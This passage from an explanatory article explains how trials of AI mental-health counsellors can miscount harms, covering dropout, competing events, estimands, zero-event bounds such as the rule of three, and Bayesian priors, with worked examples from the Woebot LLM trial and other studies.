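A larger study, which measured different outcomes, found the opposite association. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In their final analysis of 981 people, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic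 use, although parts of the paper's discussion still describe such effects. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

That last finding does not come from a randomised comparison, because participants were randomly assigned to type or speak but chose for themselves how long to use the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people use chatbots more. The adjustment cannot account for later events, such as a partner moving out in the second week, that make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

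Their sample was also selective, since the 981 people in it were only 39% of the 2,539 who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. This removed many of the lightest users, including any who had stopped because they disliked the chatbot or no longer wanted it.

So the two studies don't contradict each other. They tested different products on different people, and one mainly measured symptoms while the other measured loneliness and dependence. An AI counsellor could make someone less depressed but more dependent on it. Neither study shows whether more use would be good or bad for a given person.

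A trial could test whether more use helps by changing how much people use the same counsellor. Researchers could send extra reminders to a random half of the users, or limit their daily use, and compare everyone by assigned group. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 existing randomised trials and found that emotionally responsive replies, structured feedback and frequent interaction were associated with higher adherence. Such features were less consistently linked to depression scores. With only 11 trials, they may have missed a real benefit, but the evidence does not yet justify assuming that a design that keeps people talking also treats them.

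### When heavy use counts as harm

Fang and colleagues measured dependence with two questionnaires, each scored from 1 to 5. The emotional dependence scale, which they adapted from one about relationships with people, covers craving, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The problematic use scale covers excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life. For both, they used the answers after the first week as the baseline, so their analysis of change misses any dependence that formed during that week.

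A high craving score is ambiguous in counselling. Patients often rely on a human therapist for a while, and someone having a bad month may reasonably say that she needs her sessions. A high score for problematic use is more worrying because it reflects damage to the rest of the person's life.

Hours of use are a poor criterion by themselves. A woman might talk to an AI counsellor for two hours a day after her father dies, then gradually stop. A man might use the same counsellor for forty minutes every night, having tried and failed to cut down, while sleeping badly and no longer seeing his friends. A limit of one hour a day would flag only the woman.

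Researchers should treat heavy use as a reason to ask questions. They could record harm if the person reports failed attempts to stop, lost sleep, neglected work, or withdrawal from other people or from treatment. They should set these criteria before the trial and also ask the control group about sleep, work and social contact.

Fang and colleagues monitored daily use throughout their study and saw no extreme use, but people who used the chatbot more had higher dependence scores. A trial that counted only extreme use as harm would have recorded no harm.

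## How does dropout distort the count of harms?

Researchers usually record harm only while they are in contact with a participant, so the trial in the first invented example could not record what happened to the woman after she stopped replying. A counsellor that drives people away can therefore look safer than one that people keep using. The harmful counsellor in Steenstra and colleagues' simulated trial lost all its patients.

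### The more dangerous counsellor can have fewer recorded crises

Suppose researchers give counsellor A to 100 people and counsellor B to another 100, and follow both groups for four weeks. Users of A have a 2% risk of a crisis each week, and users of B have a 3% risk. At the end of each week, 5% of the A users still in contact leave, and 50% of the B users still in contact leave. To keep the sums simple, people who have a crisis are no more likely to leave than anyone else, and they could have another.

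| Week | A: people in contact | A: expected crises | B: people in contact | B: expected crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 95 | 1.9 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 1.8 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 85.7 | 1.7 | 12.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 371 person-weeks | 7.4 | 187.5 person-weeks | 5.6 |

The researchers would expect to record fewer crises with B than with A, even though B's users are at higher risk. If they had stayed in contact with everyone, they would have expected 8 crises with A and 12 with B.

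Cancer trials can go wrong in the same way. Unkel, Amiri and colleagues explain in *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) that researchers often stop recording adverse events soon after a patient's cancer progresses. Patients on the better drug go longer without progression, so researchers watch them for longer and record more adverse events. A simple comparison of percentages then favours the worse drug.

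The usual correction is to divide the number of crises by exposure, here the person-weeks of contact. For A this gives 7.4 ÷ 371, or 2 crises per 100 person-weeks, and for B it gives 5.6 ÷ 187.5, or 3 per 100. These rates match the weekly risks of 2% and 3%.

The result is a rate, and Unkel and colleagues advise against reporting such rates as percentages because their size depends on the unit of time. B's 187.5 person-weeks are about 3.6 person-years, so its 5.6 crises come to 1.56 per person-year. Written as a percentage, that rate would be 156%, which cannot be a person's chance of a crisis.

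The correction also assumes that the risk stays constant over time. Suppose A and B are equally dangerous, with a 4% risk in the first week, when people start to talk about painful subjects, and 1% in each later week. With the same dropout as before, the rate would be 1.8 per 100 person-weeks for A and 2.6 for B. B would look worse only because a larger share of its person-weeks falls in the first week. Comparing the groups week by week would avoid this error.

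### When the people who leave are at higher risk

A more serious weakness of exposure adjustment is that it can understate risk when the most vulnerable people leave soonest. In the first example, B's users have an average risk of 3% a week. Suppose that 50 of them are vulnerable, with a 5% weekly risk, and that 90% of this group leave each week. The other 50 have a 1% weekly risk, and 10% of them leave each week. B still loses 50 people after the first week, but the researchers would now expect to record only 4.5 crises in 227.5 person-weeks, or 1.98 per 100. This is slightly below the rate for A, because most of the person-weeks come from the low-risk users.

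Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the event happens. The censoring is informative if people who leave have a different risk from similar people who stay. Censoring at the trial's planned end is usually uninformative, because that date doesn't depend on anyone's health.

If the researchers had recorded at the start which users were vulnerable, they could correct the estimate. They would find 5 crises per 100 person-weeks among the vulnerable users and 1 per 100 among the others, and averaging the two would give the true rate of 3 per 100.

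Such adjustments don't help if the crisis itself ends contact with the person. If half of the crises in B's original group caused the person to drop out before the crisis was recorded, the researchers would expect to record 2.8 crises instead of 5.6, and the recorded rate would fall to 1.5 per 100 person-weeks.

### Three assumptions about missing answers

Unanswered questionnaires cause the same difficulty, and what researchers can do about it depends on why the answers are missing.

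- **Missing completely at random:** the gaps have nothing to do with the treatment or with any characteristic of the participants, observed or unobserved, as *Addressing missing data in randomized clinical trials* defines it. A server that deletes a random tenth of all answers would produce gaps of this kind. The remaining answers are still representative.
- **Missing at random:** the gaps depend only on things the researchers recorded. Depressed people may skip the last survey more often, but among people with the same earlier scores, those who skip it are doing no worse than those who answer. Researchers can correct for this, as they could for B's vulnerable users.
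- **Missing not at random:** the gaps depend on something the researchers did not record, even after they allow for everything they did. A participant who becomes suicidal after the fourth survey and therefore ignores the fifth is an example. The trial's own data cannot show how large the resulting error is.

Many researchers use Little's test to check the first assumption. The test compares the recorded data of people with different patterns of missing data, for example by checking whether those who missed the last survey had different depression scores at the start. A low p-value is evidence that the data are not missing completely at random. Either of the other two assumptions could then be true, as *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* explains.

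A high p-value is much less informative, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. In their 2025 meta-analysis of chatbots, Du and colleagues rated one trial at high risk of bias because 72% of its participants dropped out. They rated the other trials, which were missing about 10% of their data, as low risk on the grounds that Little's test had "confirmed" that the data were missing completely at random.

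Little's test cannot confirm that data are missing completely at random. Suppose 10 of 100 participants miss the final survey. They were exactly as depressed as the other 90 at the start, but three of them have since attempted suicide. The test would not detect a problem, because the attempts are not in the data it compares.

The test can also miss differences that are in the data, especially in small trials. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* deliberately created large, non-random gaps, and the test rejected randomness in only 5% of cases. *Investigating the missing data mechanism in quality of life outcomes* applied the test to five trials under two scenarios, and in two of the trials the result depended on the scenario.

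*A Visual Telerehabilitation Program in Virtual Reality for Age-Related Macular Degeneration* made the better choice of rejecting Little's test because the trial was too small. It also noted that several of the gaps had documented clinical or logistical explanations, which made it implausible that the data were missing completely at random. For a safety analysis, even an incomplete list of reasons for leaving is more useful than a non-significant result from Little's test.

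Du and colleagues studied average symptoms, which 10% of missing data may not change much, but missing data can distort the count of rare harms more. The Therabot trial lost only seven of its 210 participants, but a harm that affected 1% of people would probably occur in only about two participants, and both could be among the seven.

### Who left the CANreduce trial

In some trials, the people who drop out clearly differ from those who stay. Baumgartner, Schaub and colleagues (2021), in *CANreduce 2.0 Adherence-Focused Guidance for Internet Self-Help Among Cannabis Users*, randomly assigned 575 people to one of two versions of an online self-help programme or to a waiting list. The programme was not a chatbot, but it had the same difficulty keeping its users. After three months, despite emails, phone calls and the offer of a €30 voucher, only 123 people (21%) completed the final assessment.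 Those who dropped out had started with worse scores for depression, anxiety and attention problems, and more years of risky drinking.

Only 82 of the 123 answered the questionnaire on adverse effects. Sixteen of them (20%) reported a negative effect, and two said it had affected them "to a great extent".

Baumgartner and colleagues found no significant difference in adverse effects between the groups, but this comparison is very weak because so few people answered. Answers came from 44 of the 188 people with a personal online coach, 24 of the 198 with an anonymous support team, and 14 of the 189 on the waiting list. A software bug had disrupted the final emails to the waiting list, so staff could follow up those people only by phone. The bug had nothing to do with anyone's health, but it affected only one group, so even the answers lost because of it were not missing completely at random.

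The trial does not show that leavers are always in the worst health. Jabir and colleagues reviewed 41 trials of conversational agents and found no personal characteristic that reliably predicted dropout. Researchers therefore have to compare leavers with stayers in each trial. Even if the two groups looked alike at the start, they may have fared differently afterwards.

### Competing events

A competing event prevents the event of interest from happening, or greatly changes its probability. Death is the clearest example, since a participant who dies in a car accident in the second week cannot have a crisis in the third. Whether dropping out is a competing event depends on which harm the trial counts. A user who deletes the app can't have any more crises in conversation with the counsellor, but she could still attempt suicide, and the researchers would not know.

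A simple percentage treats everyone who left as if researchers had followed them to the end, so it tends to be too low. The Kaplan-Meier method, which is common in survival research, allows for people who leave early. But researchers who use it often treat competing events, such as death, as ordinary censoring. This assumes that people who died could still have a crisis later, so the result is too high. The Aalen-Johansen estimator allows for both censoring and competing events.

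*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 186 types of adverse event from 17 trials, mostly in cancer. Simple percentages were close to the Aalen-Johansen figure on average, but for some events they were too low by a factor of up to three. Kaplan-Meier figures were too high by a factor of up to five.

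Even the best of these methods can mislead if researchers choose the wrong competing events. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in an earlier paper with the same main title, counted early discontinuation of treatment as a competing event when it ended the recording of adverse events. In the first example, this gives a 7.2% chance of a crisis with A and 5.5% with B, so B looks safer again. These figures correctly estimate the chance that a user has a crisis *before leaving*. If researchers instead treat leaving as uninformative censoring, they get the chance of a crisis over the full four weeks, 7.8% with A and 11.5% with B.

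The error can also make a good counsellor look bad. Unkel and colleagues describe an imaginary treatment that halves the rate of an adverse event but cuts the rate of a competing event to a quarter. The share of patients who eventually have the adverse event rises from a half to two thirds, because they remain at risk for longer. If the competing event were leaving the app, a counsellor that lowered the rate of crises but kept its users much longer could have more recorded crises than its rival.

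### Five ways to treat people who stop

Researchers have to decide which question they are asking before choosing between such figures. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug research also known as E9(R1), recommends that they do this before a trial begins by defining an estimand. An estimand is a precise statement of the effect they want to estimate, including how they will account for people who stop in the analysis.

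Under the guideline, the trial's question must account for people who stop the treatment, since real users stop too. People who leave the study, by contrast, create missing data.

The guideline describes five strategies. Suppose a woman uses an AI counsellor for two weeks, stops because it upsets her, and attempts suicide in the sixth week of an eight-week trial.

| Strategy | Safety question | How researchers treat her case |
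|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Do people who get the counsellor come to more harm over eight weeks, whether or not they keep using it? | They count the attempt |
| Composite | How many people either come to harm or stop because the counsellor upset them? | They count her as harmed from the second week |
| While on treatment | How much harm happens while people are using the counsellor? | They do not count the attempt |
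| Hypothetical | How much harm would there be if nobody stopped? | They estimate what would have happened if she had continued |
| Principal stratum | Does the counsellor harm the kind of person who would keep using it? | They leave her out |

The treatment policy strategy is the best main choice for judging safety, because it compares everyone in the two randomised groups and includes harm that appears after people stop treatment. But it can dilute harm. If most users give up after two days and then find a human therapist, an eight-week comparison will mostly reflect the human therapy. Unkel and colleagues give this dilution as a reason why drug regulators may prefer the while-on-treatment strategy when assessing safety.

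A while-on-treatment figure is useful as a second result for an AI counsellor if researchers also report how long people stayed. ICH advises particular care with this strategy if people stop at different rates in the two groups, as they did with A and B.

The other strategies suit narrower purposes. ICH doubts that it is useful to ask what would have happened if people who stopped because of a bad reaction had carried on. The principal stratum strategy is easy to confuse with an analysis of completers, but it depends on which workbook users would have persisted with the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

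*The estimands framework*, a primer on the guideline, notes that one trial can use different strategies for different events. Researchers could apply the treatment policy strategy to people who stop out of boredom and the composite strategy to people who stop because they feel worse, but they would need to know why each person stopped. ICH suggests recording specific reasons, since an entry such as "loss to follow-up" may hide that the treatment was not working.

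### Best and worst cases

After a trial, researchers can calculate how much the missing people could change the count of harms. Suppose 100 people get an AI counsellor and 100 get a workbook, and 8 people in each group report harm. Another 22 people in the counsellor group and 10 in the workbook group never answer.

If none of the missing people came to harm, the rate is 8% in both groups. If all of them did, it is 30% with the counsellor and 18% with the workbook. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 10 percentage points in the counsellor's favour to 22 points against it. That range is 32 points wide, which is the sum of the shares missing from the two groups, 22% and 10%.

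These bounds require no assumption about the missing people, but they are often too wide to support a conclusion. In the CANreduce trial, 16 of the 575 participants reported a negative effect and 493 gave no answer, so the share with a negative effect could be anywhere from 2.8% to 88.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but the range shows how little we can learn about harm from the trial. The finding that 80% of those who answered had no negative effects doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

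Researchers can also test less extreme assumptions, an approach ICH calls sensitivity analysis. In the workbook example, about 10% of those in the counsellor group who answered had come to harm. If the rate were three times as high among those who did not answer, the rate for the whole group would be about 15%. Readers can then judge whether a threefold difference is plausible.

### Finding out what happened to the leavers

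It is better to find missing participants than to make assumptions about them. At the start of the trial, researchers can ask participants for a second way to reach them and for someone to contact if they can't be reached. They can also tell participants that deleting the app does not end their part in the study. A very short final survey about hospital visits and self-harm might get answers from people who would ignore a long one.

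If too many people leave a trial for researchers to follow up with them all, they can try to reach a random sample. Suppose 100 people have left, and staff reach all 20 of those they picked at random. If three of the 20 have come to harm, the best estimate for all 100 is 15. But if staff reach only the ten who are easiest to find, the estimate may again be distorted, because those ten may have come to harm more or less often than the rest.

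Health records can reveal some harms without any contact with participants. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* is the protocol for an American trial of two programmes for outpatients at raised risk of suicide. One offered care management, and the other offered coached online training in coping skills. The researchers planned to find suicide attempts through medical records, insurance claims and state death data, so they could count attempts the same way in every group, including the usual-care group, whose members they never contacted.

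The trial covered 18,882 outpatients. Over 18 months, 3.9% of those offered the online training harmed themselves, compared with 3.1% under usual care, a statistically significant increase. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* lists low engagement with the programmes among the trial's limitations. If the researchers had relied on what people reported while using the training, they would have missed self-harm among those who hardly used it.

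A trial of an AI counsellor could do the same if participants in both groups gave their names and consent at the start. This would be difficult for a trial that recruits anonymous users online or runs in a country without linked records. Records also cover only harm that a hospital, an insurer or a coroner learns of. They would not show that someone had become dependent on the counsellor, or had harmed themselves and told nobody.

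## What does a count of zero events show?

Researchers who stay in contact with every participant may still record no harm. Their abstract then reports "no serious adverse events", which is true of the people in the trial. Readers usually want to know the risk to future users, and to judge that they also need the size of the trial. A harm that affects one person in 20 would usually not occur in a trial of 10 people, but it would affect about 500 people in a trial of 10,000.

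### The rule of three

Suppose every user has the same probability, *p*, of a serious adverse event during a trial. One user gets through without an event with probability 1 − *p*. If users are independent, all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which the trial would have only a 5% chance of recording nothing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

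The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The bound is therefore roughly

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three, classically stated in a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 20 people, the rule gives an upper limit of 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. The gap narrows as the number of people grows. The same rule gives the upper limit of 0.5% for the 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations.

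*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 paper. An old contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent caused none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so the absence of reactions could not show that the new agent was even as safe as the old one.

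Surgeons have made the same mistake with their records. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

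A high bound does not mean that a high rate is likely. The surgeons with the smallest series had high bounds only because they had operated on few people, and they were not necessarily the most dangerous. Drug regulators use the rule to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

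The bound holds only if people's outcomes are independent, the researchers detect every event, and the participants resemble the intended users. Independence is usually a reasonable assumption, though a faulty software update could harm many users on the same day. Detecting every event is much harder. If researchers notice only half of all events, the bound on the true rate doubles. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, therefore recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long when a study reports no events.

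### Woebot's generative trial

In October 2023, Campellone, Flom and their colleagues recruited 160 adults across the United States. For two weeks, 81 used a version of the Woebot chatbot with an LLM, and 79 used the scripted version. Participants had to own a smartphone, read and write English, and be new to Woebot. The trial did not require symptoms of depression or anxiety, but it excluded people with a suicide plan, suicidal intent or a recent attempt. Woebot Health funded the trial and employed all 15 authors, and the data are confidential.

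Both versions of Woebot asked how the person felt, reflected the answer back, and then led them through an exercise in challenging negative thoughts or listing things they were grateful for. The LLM version was better at reflecting answers back. Users confirmed that it had understood their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

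Campellone and colleagues monitored adverse events in the app's conversations and at the study's assessments. They report no serious adverse events and none related to the device, and suggest that the safeguards around the LLM may be part of the reason. But the scripted group, which didn't use an LLM, had no such events either.

For the generative group, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or 3.6%, so the result is compatible with a serious event in as many as 3.6% of similar users over two weeks. (Many statistics programs print a two-sided interval by default, which would run up to 4.5%.) A product that put 1% of its users in hospital every fortnight would be alarming, but the chance of recording no events at that rate in 81 people is 0.99⁸¹, or 44%.

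Even the 3.6% bound holds only if the researchers would have learned of a serious event in any of the 81 people. Only 73 answered a question about AI at the end of the study. If the researchers had no other contact with the remaining eight, the result is zero events in 73 people, and the bound for people like them is 4.0%. The trial also could not reveal harms that take longer than two weeks to develop, such as dependence.

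### No serious events, but 20 people with alerts

The app ran a classifier on everything participants typed. The classifier's training instructions defined concerning language as a clear statement of intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to having done so recently. When the classifier flagged a message, the app offered the user a list of helplines.

In the generative group, 61 of the 81 people never set off the classifier, so 20 (about a quarter) apparently did. However, the published table lists 15 people with one alert and 2 with two, which leaves 3 unaccounted for. It also gives those 2 people as 6% of the group, but 2 of 81 is 2.5%. Five people would be 6% and would bring the total to 81, so the 2 is probably a misprint for 5. The table has another apparent error, a reference to week 8 of a two-week trial. If the 2 is right and the other 3 people had no data, 17 of 78 people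 (22%) had an alert.

In the scripted group, 13 of 78 people (17%) triggered the classifier. Campellone and colleagues describe the two groups as consistent, and with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial could have 20 alerts and zero serious adverse events because the two counts measure different things. Some of the alerts were very likely false alarms, especially since the researchers had excluded people with a suicide plan or intent. But the paper doesn't report how many alerts were correct, or what happened to the people who set them off. If someone in the trial stated an intention to harm themselves, it would have counted as a serious adverse event only if it led to an outcome such as a hospital admission. Under a broader definition of harm, the count might not have been zero.

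### 2,207 replies from 81 people

After the trial, two researchers checked all 2,207 LLM-generated replies against four rules: no advice, no diagnosis, no offensive language and no answers to off-topic questions. The lead investigator settled disagreements. Campellone and colleagues report that every reply passed.

If the replies were independent, zero failures in 2,207 would give an upper bound of 0.14% per reply, or about one in 740. This implies the same risk to users as the 3.6% figure, because each person received an average of 27 generated replies. If each reply had a 0.14% chance of failing, a person would have a 3.6% chance of getting at least one bad reply in two weeks.

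However, the replies were not independent. One person's messages tend to be about the same problems in the same style, so if the model handles one badly, it may handle several others badly too. In the trial, for example, the LLM replied in Spanish three times, which the researchers considered undesirable, and all three replies went to one user in one session. The results section counts these as passes, while the discussion calls them "3 instances of a guardrail break". If they were failures, they made up 0.14% of replies but affected 1 person in 81.

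Statisticians describe such similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if replies to the same person are no more alike than replies to different people, and 1 if they all pass or fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the standard correction, which divides the number of replies by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

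Here *m* is the average number of replies per person. The table applies this to the Woebot review.

| Correlation within a person (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of replies | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 609 | 0.49% |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 156 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 27.2 | 81 | 3.6% |

Kaur warns that using an effective number in the formula gives only an approximation, so the middle rows are rough. Researchers could normally estimate ρ from their data, but a review with no failures cannot show whether failures cluster. Using the number of people is therefore safer. It requires only that different people are independent, and it bounds the share of users who would ever receive a bad reply, which is closer to what a prospective user wants to know.

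Similar problems arise when researchers score many texts from few people. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated data with multiple texts from each person. Intervals were accurate only when adjusted for both the effective sample size and the small number of people. Fewer than half of the psychology articles in Anglin's informal search reported any measure of uncertainty for their classifiers.

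The review's four rules also limit what its count of zero can show. When one user told Woebot only that they felt hungover, the LLM replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed because no rule covered cheerful remarks about heavy drinking. No rule covered crises either. The app sensibly never sent flagged messages to the LLM, so the model did not have to answer the messages that looked most dangerous. If the classifier missed a suicidal message, the LLM's reply was among the 2,207, but the raters did not score whether it dealt with the danger.

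The LLM also played a small part in the conversations. Participants in the generative group averaged 267 exchanges with Woebot but only 27 generated replies, so most of what they read was probably scripted.

### The people whom a trial excludes

A count of zero events applies only to people like those in the trial. Kaur shows that observing no events in one population puts no upper limit on the rate in another, unless some assumption links the two. The trial by Campellone and colleagues included no one with a recent suicide attempt, if participants answered the screening questions truthfully. Its result for that group is therefore zero events in zero people, which is compatible with any rate up to 100%.

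The people excluded from a trial may account for most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would use a counsellor after its release. Fifty of them have recently attempted suicide and have a 4% risk of a serious event in two weeks. The other 950 have a risk of 0.1%. On average, the 50 would have 2 events and the 950 about 1, so a trial that excluded the 50 would miss the group with two thirds of the events. A two-week trial with 81 of the lower-risk people would record no events 92% of the time. Recruiting thousands more of them would lower the upper bound on their risk but would not measure the risk to the 50.

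The same applies to small subgroups within a trial. If 10 of 81 participants had suicidal thoughts without a plan, and none came to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm for people like them would be 26%.

A trial that excludes high-risk people is a fair test of the released product if the company will keep them out as strictly as the researchers did. There is no assurance of this when anyone can download the chatbot, and users can easily answer a screening question in an app falsely.

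### How many people would be enough?

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, also use the formula to plan small trials, by choosing a rate to rule out and solving for *n*. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If 7 patients also took a protective treatment and none lost any hearing, the researchers could be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment was below 31%.

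For rarer harms, the numbers grow quickly.

| Harm rate | Chance that 81 people have no events | People without an event needed to put the 95% bound below this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 29 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 44% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

To show that a serious harm affects fewer than 1 user in 1,000, researchers therefore need about 3,000 people and no events. If one person has an event, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. A trial of this size is also likely to fail unless the true rate is far below 1 in 1,000. It would record no events only 22% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 2,000, and only 74% of the time even if it were 1 in 10,000.

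These figures are for the total rate of events from any cause during the trial. To show that a counsellor doesn't raise that rate, researchers must compare it with the rate in a control group, which takes far more people. A run of zeros also isn't a good reason to stop collecting data, although constant zeros were enough to stop under the rule used in Steenstra and colleagues' simulated trial.

### Adding what researchers already know

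The rule of three uses only the trial's data. Nobody believed beforehand that Woebot might put half of its users in hospital, and it seems wasteful to ignore that. Researchers can use such knowledge through Bayesian statistics. They describe their beliefs about the rate before the trial as a probability distribution, called the prior, then update it with the trial's data. From the updated distribution, called the posterior, they can state a probability that the rate is below a given figure. A confidence bound doesn't give this probability, although people often read it that way.

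The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Using it is equivalent to having already seen *a* events among *a* + *b* people. After a trial of *n* people with no events, the equivalent is *a* events among *a* + *b* + *n* people. The next table applies four priors to the Woebot result of zero events in 81 people. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are standard choices for assuming as little as possible, and the other two are invented.

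| Prior | Acts like having seen | Average estimate after the trial | 95% probability that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 event in 2 people | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Jeffreys | Half an event in 1 person | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Optimistic | 1 event in 100 people | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Wary | 5 events in 100 people | 2.8% | 5.0% |

These priors would give similar answers if there were plenty of events, but with none, the upper limit varies threefold, and even the two supposedly neutral priors disagree. Both of those assign a 50% probability to rates above 50%, which is absurd for most medical risks. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors aren't really neutral when the count is zero, and that researchers should use what they know. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was under five times as high. After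 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

They also show that a cautious-looking bound can mislead when used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to have the rare disorder, Smith needed the test's false-positive rate, but there had been no false positives so far. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 3 in 13,000, and using that limit put the chance that she was ill at 1.8%. A Bayesian estimate that drew on expert opinion put it at 5.3%, about three times as high. Similarly, if staff assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a crisis detector that had never raised a false alarm, they might dismiss its first alert too readily.

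The Bayesian approach is only as reliable as its prior, and few studies of generative counsellors have formally monitored adverse events, so there is little evidence on which to base one. A company might choose the optimistic prior for its own product while a critic chose the wary one, and data from 81 people could not show which was more accurate. Researchers who use a prior should state it before the trial and show how the result changes under a less favourable one. They should also report the simple bound, which readers can check in their heads.

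### What small trials are good for

A small first trial limits how many people an untested AI counsellor could hurt, and it shows whether researchers can recruit people, keep them in the study and run the software as planned. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from an American government centre that funds health research, says a pilot should answer "Can I do this?" rather than "Does this intervention work?" It lists assessing safety among the common misuses of pilot studies. It says they can't provide useful safety information except in extreme cases, such as a death or repeated serious events, and that researchers who see no problems cannot conclude that the treatment is safe.

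A small trial is informative about common harms. If a counsellor caused serious events in 10% of its users, a trial of 81 people would almost certainly record at least one. Kaur argues similarly that a clean result in a safety test of a language model can be strong evidence about frequent harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. By Kaur's method, Woebot's count of zero is 80 times as likely at a true rate of 5% as at 10%, but only 1.04 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000.

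The Woebot trial did some of what a small trial should do. Before it began, testers played 42 invented users and found no violations of the app's rules. Real users then prompted the Spanish replies and the remark about the hangover within two weeks. Campellone and colleagues call their trial exploratory and their evidence initial, but they do not give an upper bound for the rate of serious adverse events. The abstract could have reported "No serious adverse events in 81 people over two weeks (upper 95% bound 3.6%)."

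## How can rare events be compared between groups and pooled across trials?

Researchers who compare rare events in a counsellor group and a control group usually find "no significant difference", which means only that chance could easily explain any difference they saw.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal safety

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. If the risks in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, researchers who want 80% power at the usual 5% significance level need about

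people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Researchers need about 2,300 people per group (7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001) to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and about 23,500 per group to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. They would expect about 70 events in total in both cases. The power to detect a doubling of a rare risk depends almost entirely on the number of events, so a trial with five events has little power however many people took part.

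*Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* found that in 47% of 184 drug trials, researchers tested adverse events for significance even though the trial lacked the power to detect a difference. In one trial of 171 people, 14 people taking the drug clopidogrel and 19 taking placebo had an adverse event. The trial had only a 13% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The researchers concluded that adverse events did not increase significantly, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 17 percentage points lower with the drug to 6.6 points higher.

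McFadyen and colleagues describe the Limbic app and the workbook as having "equivalent safety profiles". Adverse events occurred in 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users, and a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points fewer with the app to 7 more. This is fair evidence against a large increase in everyday complaints, but it provides almost no information about serious harm because neither group had a serious event.

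A very large trial can detect a modest increase in serious harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports an American trial with 18,882 outpatients, in which 206 people harmed themselves after being offered online training and 162 did so under usual care. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people in each group had a first event, was 1.29. In a trial a tenth of the size, we would expect about 21 cases against 16, and the difference would most likely not have been statistically significant.

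### One event against none

Suppose one of 100 people with an AI counsellor has a serious adverse event, and none of 100 people in the control group does. Four standard methods for comparing the groups give very different results.

| Method | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio after adding 0.5 to each cell | 3.0 | 0.12 to 75 |
| Peto odds ratio | 7.4 | 0.15 to 372 |
| Risk difference | 1 percentage point | −1 to 3 points |
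| Fisher's exact test | *p* = 1 | None |

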